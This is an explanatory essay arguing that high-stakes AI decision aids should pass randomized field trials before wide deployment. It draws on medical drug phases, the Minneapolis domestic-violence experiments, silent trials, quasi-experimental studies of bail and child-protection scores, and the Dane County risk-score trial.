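# Randomized field trials as a condition for deploying high-stakes AI

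## What it means to make deployment depend on a randomized trial

In a randomized trial, chance decides who or what gets a new treatment, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. Drug regulators rely on such trials before they let a company sell a medicine. The same condition could apply to AI systems that shape decisions about bail, policing, child protection, medical care and similar matters. Under such a rule, called a deployment gate, nobody may use a system widely until a randomized trial on real cases has shown acceptable effects. Many of these systems are decision aids, which give a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision.

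In Harvard Business Review (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz called for randomized trials of algorithms before they are used. She wrote that anyone could design an algorithm and use it to decide who got a loan, a job or a prison sentence, without first having to produce evidence. She pointed to Michigan, where the state unemployment agency, using an algorithm, falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud. She suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to ensure that testing was adequate.

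Véliz's main argument concerns self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a widely used hiring algorithm rates an applicant as a poor prospect, so nobody hires her. An auditor who later checks the algorithm's record finds a low score and no job, and counts the prediction as correct. Véliz proposes dividing applicants into two groups. The algorithm scores everyone, but employers use the scores for only one group, and people assess the other. If low-scoring applicants in the second group go on to do well, that is good evidence that the algorithm is faulty.

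The design is good, but human assessors also reject applicants, and nobody learns how those applicants would have done. The article also overstates what trials can show when it presents them as a way to find out whether an algorithm predicts from causes or mere correlations. A trial measures what happens when people use a system, but it doesn't explain why the system gives the scores it does.

### Why chance does the assigning

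A hypothetical hospital treats 2,000 patients a year for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the year before it installs an AI alert, 200 of them (10%) die. The next year, the hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each of two groups. Nurses see the alert for patients in one group. For the other, the control group, the alert stays hidden and nurses work as before. By the end of the year, 80 patients in the alert group (8.0%) and 84 in the control group (8.4%) have died.

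The death rate fell by two percentage points from the previous year in the alert group, and by 1.6 points among patients whose nurses never saw the alert. A manager who looked only at the alert group would credit the alert with the full two points. Some of that drop may have come from extra staff or a mild winter. Whatever the cause, it affected both groups alike, so comparing them removes it and leaves 0.4 points. Random assignment also balances differences between patients, including those that nobody recorded, apart from chance differences that matter less as the number of patients grows.

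Even the 0.4 points may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2.8 points fewer deaths to 2.0 points more. The trial was too small for the hospital to tell whether the alert works.

Suppose that nurses ignored the alert for 300 of the 1,000 patients, many of them already close to death, and that 45 of those 300 died. Among the other 700, 35 died, or 5%. A vendor could advertise that 5% against the control group's 8.4%, but the comparison would be unfair because only the control group still includes its sickest patients. Intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by comparing the groups as assigned, whether or not staff used the tool. It also shows the hospital what will happen if it installs the alert, given how its nurses behave.

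### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

An alert from a predictive model changes a patient's outcome only if someone sees it and acts differently because of it, and the new action helps. For this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model amounts to a change of policy, and that evaluators should study the resulting decisions and outcomes as well as the predictions.

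Their cases show how predictions can fail to help people. In one large pilot, researchers randomized which caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended employment programs for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good recommendations could hardly have helped anyone find work. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects on students. By contrast, a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University found that advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An accurate score does no good if staff have nothing to offer the people it identifies, so a crude score that prompts useful action can help more.

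Even a system's accuracy often drops in a new setting. When outside researchers tested a widely deployed sepsis model from the software company Epic, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that many buyers cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures to predict how well a system will work in their own setting.

### How medicine does it

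Drug developers test a drug in steps, exposing few people to it while little is known about it. *Step 3*, a public FDA guide to clinical research, describes four phases.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers must learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Further safety data and early signs of efficacy | About 33% |
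| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; rarer and long-term side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in wider use | – |

The pass rates, multiplied together, imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Most of the drugs that failed had looked promising enough to give to people, which is the best argument for using the same method for AI.

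The standard that Véliz invoked has loosened since she wrote. The FDA still tells developers in its guide to bring data from two large controlled trials, an expectation that dates from the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), by two of the agency's top officials, made a single trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. New approvals had already most often rested on one study since 2017, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026). Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

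The one-trial default probably does not suit decision aids. The confirmatory evidence for a drug can come from its known mechanism, from animal models or from other drugs of the same class. But the effect of a decision aid depends on the particular judges or nurses who use it, and there is no equivalent of an animal model for testing how they will respond.

### What happened when police acted on one trial

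Policing offers a closer precedent, because chance determined what officials did to people. From early 1981 to mid-1982, the Police Foundation, a private research body, and the Minneapolis Police Department randomly assigned police responses to minor domestic assaults. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes how each officer carried a pad of color-coded report forms arranged in random order. The officer took the action on the top form: arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours, or give advice, which could include mediation.

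The experiment produced 314 cases. In police records for the next six months, about 10% of suspects repeated their violence after arrest, 19% after advice and 24% after an order to leave. In interviews with victims, the corresponding rates were 19%, 37% and 33%. These percentages come from a statistical model. *The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2002) reports a smaller gap in the unadjusted rates from police records, with 14% for arrested suspects and 21% for the others.

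Random assignment mattered because a before-and-after comparison would have made every response look successful. Among the victims whom researchers interviewed, 80% said that the suspect had assaulted them in the previous six months. After advice, the worst of the responses, 37% of suspects repeated, so a department that tried only advice could have concluded that it worked.

Intention-to-treat analysis, which compares cases by assigned treatment, also mattered because officers did not always follow the assignment. They arrested 99% of the suspects assigned to arrest, but gave advice in only 78% of the cases assigned to advice and separated the couple in only 73% of those assigned to separation, mostly because they made an arrest instead. Of the 136 people they arrested, 45 had been assigned to advice or separation. Those 45 were probably the more difficult suspects, so sorting cases by what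 police actually did would have made arrest look less effective than it was.

The trial had weaknesses. Officers could see which action came next before they decided whether a case qualified. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases, and only 161 victims gave all twelve follow-up interviews. Sherman and Berk asked for replications and warned that laws requiring arrest in every such case would be premature.

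Even so, in a survey of 117 big-city police departments, the share whose preferred policy was arrest rose from 10% in 1984 to 43% in 1986 (Sherman and Cohn, 1989, *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*). The experiment was one of several causes, including a federal task force and a television film. *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) reports that about fifteen state legislatures had made arrest mandatory by the early 1990s.

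Meanwhile the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid for replications, which researchers completed in Charlotte, Colorado Springs, Dade County, Milwaukee and Omaha. This time officers had to declare a case eligible before they learned the assignment. The results conflicted. In Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee, arrest did no better than the alternatives, according to a summary on VAWnet, an online library on violence against women. In Milwaukee, Sherman and colleagues found that arrest deterred violence at first, but arrests with brief custody led to more frequent violence in the long run.

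Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001), in *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*, later pooled 4,032 cases from the five sites. By victims' accounts, an estimated 36% of suspects in the arrest group offended again, against 48% of the rest. In police records the reduction was only about 4%, too small to distinguish from chance, and they found no period in which arrest made violence more likely. The better-known result, from the victim interviews, depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw interview data the two groups were nearly identical, at 43% and 42%. One reason is that Milwaukee assigned two-thirds of its suspects to arrest and also had one of the higher rates of repeat violence, so the raw totals mix the effect of arrest with differences between cities, and it is right to adjust for this.

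Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, traced deaths among the 1,125 Milwaukee victims 23 years later, an outcome nobody had planned to measure. Of the victims whose partners were assigned to arrest, 9.3% had died, compared with 5.7% of those whose partners were assigned to a warning. The risk was 1.64 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.63, so the data fit anything from a trivial increase to well over a doubling. Illness caused most of the deaths, and homicide only three. This exploratory finding comes from one city and could easily be wrong, but a six-month follow-up could not have detected it.

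The pooled evidence suggests that the Minneapolis experiment found the right direction of effect but overestimated its size, and it could not show where or for whom arrest might backfire. The law professor Richard Lempert had objected early on that a cancer drug would have needed substantial further testing before general release. Sherman and Cohn replied that they saw no sign that medicine waits for replication, and that publicity encourages replication. That may be true of doctors, but the FDA of the time expected two trials. A better defense is that police must do something at every call, and one trial is a better guide than none. This defense applies less well to a new AI system, since an agency that waits can carry on as before. Waiting delays the benefits if the system is good, but any harm from acting early is harder to undo. Maxwell and colleagues, for example, knew of no jurisdiction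 that had revised its arrest policy after the mixed replications.

In a second Minneapolis experiment, *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, Sherman and Weisburd (1995) randomly assigned extra patrols to 55 of 110 small high-crime locations for a year. Those locations got about twice as much patrol presence as the others. Sherman and Weisburd report that crime calls fell by 6% to 13% and that observers saw disorder half as often. Crime-forecasting software, which also tells police where to patrol, has to beat results like these to justify its price. According to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department catalog of program evaluations, errors in the 1989 data led the researchers to analyze four different periods and judge one most suitable. They were open about this, but a vendor with the same freedom could pick the period that made its product look best, so a deployment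 gate needs the analysis fixed in advance.

### How a gate differs from other checks

A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of questions or past cases. Nobody acts on the output, so a benchmark can't measure whether caseworkers would ignore it. In an audit, auditors inspect the system, its data and its errors, often group by group. They can catch a discriminatory score more cheaply than a trial can, and before it affects anyone. But if they judge accuracy from records that the system itself has shaped, they run into the problem Véliz describes, that nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

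Monitoring after release corresponds to Phase 4 and offers the best chance of catching harms too rare to appear among a few thousand cases. Once everyone is on the system, though, there is no control group, so it is easy to repeat the hospital manager's mistake. A sensible regulator would want all of these checks. Requiring a randomized trial adds a fair comparison before wide use, and a bad result stops the rollout.

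### What someone running a gate must decide

Designers of a drug trial, on the FDA's list, settle who can take part, how many people and for how long, whether there is a control group, and how they will collect and analyze the data. For an AI system the choices include these:

- Which systems need a trial, and which can go ahead on weaker evidence?
- What does the control group get, and which outcome counts: the decision that an official makes, or what happens to the person afterwards?
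- Does chance assign cases, members of staff or whole places? A nurse who learns something from the alert on one patient may treat the next one differently.
- How large must the trial be, and how long must researchers follow people?
- Whose consent does the trial need, and what might people in either group lose?
- How fast may use grow while the trial runs, and what result ends it early?
- Must the system prove a benefit, or is it enough to show that it is not worse than current practice by more than a margin fixed in advance?
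- How many trials, in how many places, justify use everywhere?
- How much can the developer change the model before the old result stops counting?
- Who can refuse permission, and who can withdraw it when later trials disagree?

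## Deciding whether a system needs a trial

A randomized trial costs far more than a test on old records, and it exposes people to a system that may harm them. Few AI systems go through one, even in medicine. Of the 1,357 FDA-authorized AI medical devices that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues studied, only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and just three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (reported in HealthDay, 2026). Hospitals could not run randomized trials of all the others, so a deployment gate needs criteria for which systems can pass on cheaper evidence.

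### Rejecting a tool on paper

The easiest check is to read the specification and ask whether the tool predicts what its users think it predicts, which requires no new data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls this property validity and treats it as a prerequisite for fairness. One of its examples is a score meant to show which defendants will commit another crime. Developers often train such scores on re-arrests, because nobody has a record of the crimes that police never discovered. But arrest rates differ by race even for offenses that people of all races commit at similar rates, so a score that predicts re-arrest well can still be a poor predictor of crime.

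A trial would not necessarily expose that flaw. If the researchers also count re-arrests as the outcome, the trial shares the tool's error, and a court could jail the people whom police watch most closely and record the result as a success. An agency should refuse such a tool, or make the developer fix it, before randomizing anyone. It should also refuse a tool that it could not lawfully use whatever the results, such as one whose score depends on a characteristic that officials must legally ignore, because a trial would put people at risk for nothing.

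This argument has limits, because an imperfect stand-in may still improve on the guesses of human officials, who don't know who will reoffend either. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child protection, predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, which is an official decision and not a measure of abuse. Coston and colleagues recount that the tool's developers defended this choice by showing that the score also identified children at higher risk of a hospital visit for an injury. When a developer has evidence of that kind and a trial could count injuries directly, running the trial makes more sense than continuing to argue about the stand-in.

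### Past data and silent trials

A test on past data shows how well a model would have predicted outcomes that are already known. It is inexpensive and can quickly eliminate a bad model, but live data may differ from past data. In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past data, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one) was 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and the model labeled every kidney as obstructed.

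The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more trouble on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUC rose to about 0.85 once the team saved the new images as JPEGs. After retraining, it reached about 0.9 in a second silent trial, which, like the first, did not affect any child's treatment. The model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

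A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would get and whether the model does worse for some groups of patients. It can't show whether anyone would benefit, because nobody acts on the output, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Once people do act on it, accuracy becomes misleading. If nurses save patients flagged by an alert, fewer flagged patients die, which makes the alert look less accurate. For bail, even a silent trial gives incomplete data, because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

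Hospitals also run silent trials in very different ways and measure different things, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced a global review of these trials. A regulator who accepts silent trials as evidence would have to specify what to measure.

### Comparing trends

Once staff act on a system's output, evaluators need to know what would have happened without the system. In a quasi-experiment, they compare people who got the system with people who didn't, although something other than chance decided who got it. The crudest version compares outcomes before and after launch, which is the mistake the hospital manager made with the sepsis alert. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) shows that if results were already improving, such a comparison can make a system look helpful even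 when it slowed the improvement.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool for screening reports of child neglect in August 2016. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 for each report, and call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. For most families that score above 17, the default is to investigate, though a supervisor can override it. Many people feared that such tools would worsen racial disparities. Partly for that reason, officials in Oregon stopped using one and officials in California abandoned plans for another.

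*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before screeners had the tool, they investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points, or 31%, smaller. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap fell by 48%, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

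Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it measures how the difference between two groups changes after a tool is introduced. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The method assumes parallel trends, here that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. This assumption would fail if the county had started another effort to reduce disparities in 2016, or if the opioid crisis, which hit mainly white communities, had drawn more investigators to white families. The researchers adjusted for drug and alcohol allegations and saw no consistent trend in the gap before 2016.

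For removals into foster care, the researchers had a better comparison. State law requires an investigation of certain reports, mainly those alleging abuse, so the tool could not affect whether staff investigated them. Relative to those cases, the racial gap in removals narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half, though the estimate is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level.

The evidence that the tool narrowed the racial gap is fairly good, although two of the three authors disclose that they built it under contract to the county. The gap in investigations partly reopened in later years but stayed smaller among the highest-scoring families. It is much less clear whether the tool protected children. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that it did, because fewer children whom screeners had not referred for investigation entered foster care within six months. But that count excludes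 investigated families, so sending more high-risk families to investigators lowers it whether or not the investigations help.

### Comparing either side of a line

Researchers can also compare cases just on either side of a sharp boundary, a method called regression discontinuity. On January 14, 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from giving no defendants a research-based risk score to giving one to more than three-quarters of them. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares people booked into jail shortly before and after that date.

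The researchers assumed that nothing else that mattered changed abruptly on that date. The county had not announced the change, so defendants could hardly have timed their arrests around it. The researchers also tested whether defendants' age, race, criminal history and other characteristics changed abruptly at that date. Two of the 21 tests showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. The assumption would still fail if the county had changed another bail rule on the same day, because the method can't separate the effects of two simultaneous changes.

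In the final version of their paper, Sloan and colleagues (2025) estimate that the policy increased release without a money bond by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%. Violent crime before trial did not rise, but there was weak evidence that nonviolent crime did. Neither benefit lasted beyond two months, so a regulator who looked only at the first few weeks would have approved the score based on a temporary effect.

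The boundary can also be a score. In Virginia, a risk assessment recommends an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent felony offenders who score below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above. This comparison assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which would be wrong if the people filling in the form changed answers to bring sympathetic defendants below the cut-off.

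Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendation. But everyone in the comparison had a score, so it couldn't show whether Virginia was better off with scores than without them. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the state adopted the tool. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders had not changed, because judges had become harsher with high scorers as well as more lenient with low scorers. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though their age raised their scores. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 6-point effect, and a buyer might easily mistake it for a reduction in imprisonment.

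### Matching similar people

When there is no sharp boundary and no second group with a parallel trend, researchers can look for untreated people who resemble the treated ones in the available records. In 2013 the Chicago police piloted a list of 426 people whom a model rated at highest risk of gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive help. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) matched them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

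Matching removes only recorded differences. If the people on the list were more deeply involved in gun violence than their records showed, that alone could explain the extra arrests and could also hide a real drop in victimization. Citywide homicide figures showed no benefit either, so a large hidden benefit is unlikely. Still, the extra arrests are a warning sign that no test of the list's accuracy could have revealed, because they depended on what officers did with the names.

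### When to require a trial

Random assignment makes these assumptions unnecessary. It can also provide evidence before a system spreads, whereas the Allegheny, Travis County, Virginia and Chicago studies all evaluated tools that officials had already deployed. But randomized trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends first learning what one can from past data and silent trials.

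Whether a system needs a trial depends first on the harm its errors could cause. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a clinic can usually rebook a lost appointment. When harm is severe or permanent, fixing the system later does not help the people it has already hurt.

Uncertainty about how staff will respond matters nearly as much. The results in Virginia and Chicago depended on choices that judges and police officers made after they saw the output. If software acts with little human discretion, a silent trial leaves less uncertainty.

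Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how many people the system will affect. A $1 million trial adds $1 per case if the tool will handle a million cases, but $1,000 per case if it will handle a thousand. Small agencies that use the same tool could share a trial.

The outcome must also be common enough for a trial to detect a change in it. If one case in ten ends badly, a trial of several thousand cases can detect a one-fifth drop in that rate. If only one in 100,000 does, no affordable trial can detect a change, and the regulator has to rely on technical tests, limits on use and monitoring.

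Finally, a trial needs a comparison group that does not yet have the system. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) considers randomized trials usually unfeasible where risk tools are already common and strict policies govern their use. He instead matched more than a million child-welfare investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted such tools. Investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall but more often among high-risk children, and the effects varied by county. Researchers have randomized child-protection workers' access to a score, so trials are possible in this field, but delaying a tool for some staff is much easier than taking it away later.

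Severe harm and unpredictable staff behavior are reasons to demand a trial, while a rare outcome or the lack of an untreated group makes one hard to run. A regulator should therefore consider these two kinds of criteria separately rather than add them all up. If a dangerous system can't be tested in a trial, the regulator should limit its use more tightly instead of making it easier to approve.

| | Appointment scheduler | Sepsis alert | Bail score |
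|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from errors | Wasted or delayed visit, usually fixable | Death, or needless treatment | Needless detention, or a new crime |
| Staff response | Little discretion | Nurses may ignore alerts or tire of them | Judges may override the score |
| People affected | Most patients | Many patients in a large hospital | Most people arrested |
| Frequency of outcome | Missed visits are common | Deaths are common among sepsis patients | Detention is common, violent crime on release is rarer |
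| Untreated group | Easy to keep | Available until the alert becomes standard care | Available in courts without a score |
| Evidence to require | Past data, then monitoring | Silent trial, then randomized trial | Validity check, then randomized trial |

The hospital could still randomize the scheduler, since a trial would cost almost nothing and give an answer within weeks, but the law doesn't need to require one. Whether to require a trial depends on how the program is used. If the same program decided which patients saw a cancer specialist first, a delay could be fatal, and it would need the same evidence as the sepsis alert.

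A hospital could reject the sepsis alert after the silent stage, without exposing any patients to it, if the alert missed two-thirds of sepsis patients, as outside researchers found Epic's model did. An alert that did well would still need a randomized trial, because an accurate warning can come too late or go unread.

The case for a trial is strongest for the bail score. About a third of felony defendants in the United States stay in jail because they can't pay bail, according to Sloan and colleagues, so even a small change in judges' behavior affects many people. Travis County gave up its best chance of measuring that change when it switched almost everyone over in a day. If it had randomly chosen which defendants got a score during the first year, it would have had a control group and could have measured how the effect faded month by month.

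## Choosing the comparison and the outcome: trials in bail hearings

When Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced a bail score in 2017, it chose almost at random which hearings would have one. Travis County had missed its chance to do this. Before such a trial starts, researchers have to choose what to compare and which outcome to measure.

Trials in bail hearings usually test access to a decision aid. A judge must still make the decision, so researchers can't assign half the cases to an algorithm, but they can randomize whether the judge sees its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three systems: a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. A trial of access directly compares only the first two. It includes no cases decided by AI alone, although accuracy figures describe that system and a county comes close to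 adopting it when it presses judges to follow the recommendations.

### The Dane County trial

The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers built with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime before the case ends. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation with a formula adapted to its own laws and priorities. The assessment is a weighted checklist, far simpler than a modern AI model, but a judge can follow or ignore its recommendation just as they could an AI model's.

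In Dane County, which includes Madison, a court commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner could give a signature bond, where the arrestee promises to return and pays nothing, or set cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to get out. The choice did not fully determine who went free, because some people paid their bail and some with signature bonds stayed in jail for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

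Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial with the county. If a case number was even, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer got a printout of the score (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). If it was odd, the software would not print one. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew which was coming next (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A prosecutor therefore couldn't steer a case into one group, as officers in Minneapolis could have done. Everyone in the courtroom could also see the number and notice a missing printout.

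The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each for two years. The county made several other changes around that time. It had recently cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, it stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant, and it began to offer text-message reminders of court dates in the same month the score started. People in both groups could get the reminders, so they don't distort the comparison between the groups.

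The control group got ordinary practice, in which the commissioner read a police affidavit, heard from both lawyers and could look up court records himself. Jason Hanson, who heard the vast majority of the cases, told the researchers that as he got to know the score, he could partly guess it without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike. So the trial measured what a printout added for an experienced official who already had much of the same information, not whether risk scores are useful in general.

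Hanson called the score "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. Before the researchers had results to share, Greiner asked him how he would react if the score turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail, and Hanson said he would be "astonished."

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score changed bail decisions without significantly changing outcomes. Among people with a 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% without the printout to 30% with it. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. There was no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail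 or racial fairness either.

Counts from the first year show how the changed decisions offset one another. In the earlier version of their paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the commissioner's decisions with the recommendations for 1,891 people, using only each person's first arrest in the study.

| | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
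| **Without the printout (943 cases)** | | |
| Commissioner gave signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Commissioner set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| **With the printout (948 cases)** | | |
| Commissioner gave signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Commissioner set cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The printout raised agreement with the recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group. When the score recommended bail, he set it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without. When it recommended a signature bond, he set bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without. As in Virginia, judgments became harsher for some people and milder for others, with little change in the total.

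### What "no effect" can mean

Danser and colleagues conclude that the score caused no harm and "simply had no effect." The data can't support either claim in that form.

In the interim report, Greiner and colleagues test for an effect by assuming that the score made no difference to anyone and having a computer randomly divide the first year's 2,262 cases into two new groups, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, and the researchers call the result significant if it is below 5%. A high p-value means that chance alone could easily have produced the gap. The final summary wrongly describes such a gap as most likely due to chance, because a small real effect could produce the same gap just as easily.

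A confidence interval is more useful here. Judging from the interim figures, the full trial had around 5,000 cases. With new crime at 28% in a group of 2,500 with the score and 27% in a group of 2,500 without it, a rough 95% interval runs from 1.5 percentage points less crime with the score to 3.5 points more. For rarer outcomes, the interval can include a larger proportional increase. In the first-year counts that Imai and colleagues published, new violent crime followed in 60 of 948 cases with the score and 49 of 943 without it. The interval for that difference runs from about one point less to three points more. Three points would be a rise of around 60%, because the base rate was only 5%. The score very probably did not cause a rise that large, but the first year's data could not rule it out.

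Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, which they call best guesses. One is that the score did not sort people well, since those with high scores missed hearings only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another.

If that estimate is roughly right, it matters more than the comparison of 28% with 27%. Among people with a score of 5, the printout moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail kept one in 20 of those people from offending, the change prevented less than one offense per 100 people with that score. Across all arrestees, harsher and milder decisions offset each other, so the expected effect is close to zero and too small for a trial of this size to detect. A more accurate score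 would have faced the same limit. The obvious reform would be to set less bail, which doesn't require a score. An agency should therefore find out whether a decision affects the outcome before testing for years a tool meant to improve that decision.

### The mistakes nobody can see

To judge whether a score improves decisions rather than just changing them, researchers have to know which decisions were mistakes. If the commissioner gives a signature bond and the person commits a crime, the mistake appears in the records. If he sets cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond, the mistake doesn't appear, because nobody observes what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases researchers can label as right or wrong. The same problem arises with Véliz's rejected job applicants.

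The problem also complicates the first of the Dane County explanations. If the commissioner tended to keep the most worrying high scorers in jail, the high scorers who got out were safer than average for their score. That would make the score look worse at sorting people by risk than it was.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use random assignment to get around part of the problem. Their notation is compact:

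- A is the recommendation: 1 for cash bail, 0 for a signature bond.
- Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 if not.
- D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the recommendation, and D(0) the decision without it. Each equals 1 for cash bail.
- Y(0) is 1 if the person would offend after a signature bond and 0 if not. Here the zero in brackets refers to the bail decision, not to the printout.

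A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended after a signature bond. If FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each error, the harm from a judge's errors is FN + ℓ × FP, where ℓ is the harm of a needless cash bail relative to the harm of an offense by someone with a signature bond. When ℓ = 1, this is the error rate.

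For the method to work, cases must be assigned at random, and each must have some chance of landing in either group. Showing the judge the score must affect the arrestee only through the bail decision. One case's assignment must also not affect another case, so the researchers keep only first arrests.

The argument then takes three steps. Researchers can count false negatives in each group, and also true negatives (TN), the people who got signature bonds and behaved well. Next, everyone who would behave well after a signature bond either got one, and is a true negative, or got cash bail, and is a false positive. So TN + FP is the share of people who would behave well. Finally, random assignment makes that share the same in both groups, apart from chance:

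TN(with score) + FP(with score) = TN(without) + FP(without)

Rearranging gives the difference that the researchers want:

FP(with score) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with score)

Nobody knows how many false positives there are in either group, but the records are enough to estimate the difference between the two numbers. The first-year counts for new crime are an example.

| Share of all cases | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
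|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (FN) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime (TN) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Needless cash bail (FP) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

Overall, the error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use slightly updated data and adjust for the characteristics of each case, also find no significant change and call their estimates relatively precise. The adjustment should narrow the interval somewhat, but the first-year data are still consistent with the tool being either useful or harmful.

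The trial's design guarantees random assignment, but not all of the assumptions they say it guarantees. The commissioner ordinarily mentioned the score aloud when he announced a decision, and court staff often brought it up if he forgot, so arrestees could hear and react to it. The recommendation also covered how closely to supervise people after release, and supervision could change their behavior even if bail stayed the same.

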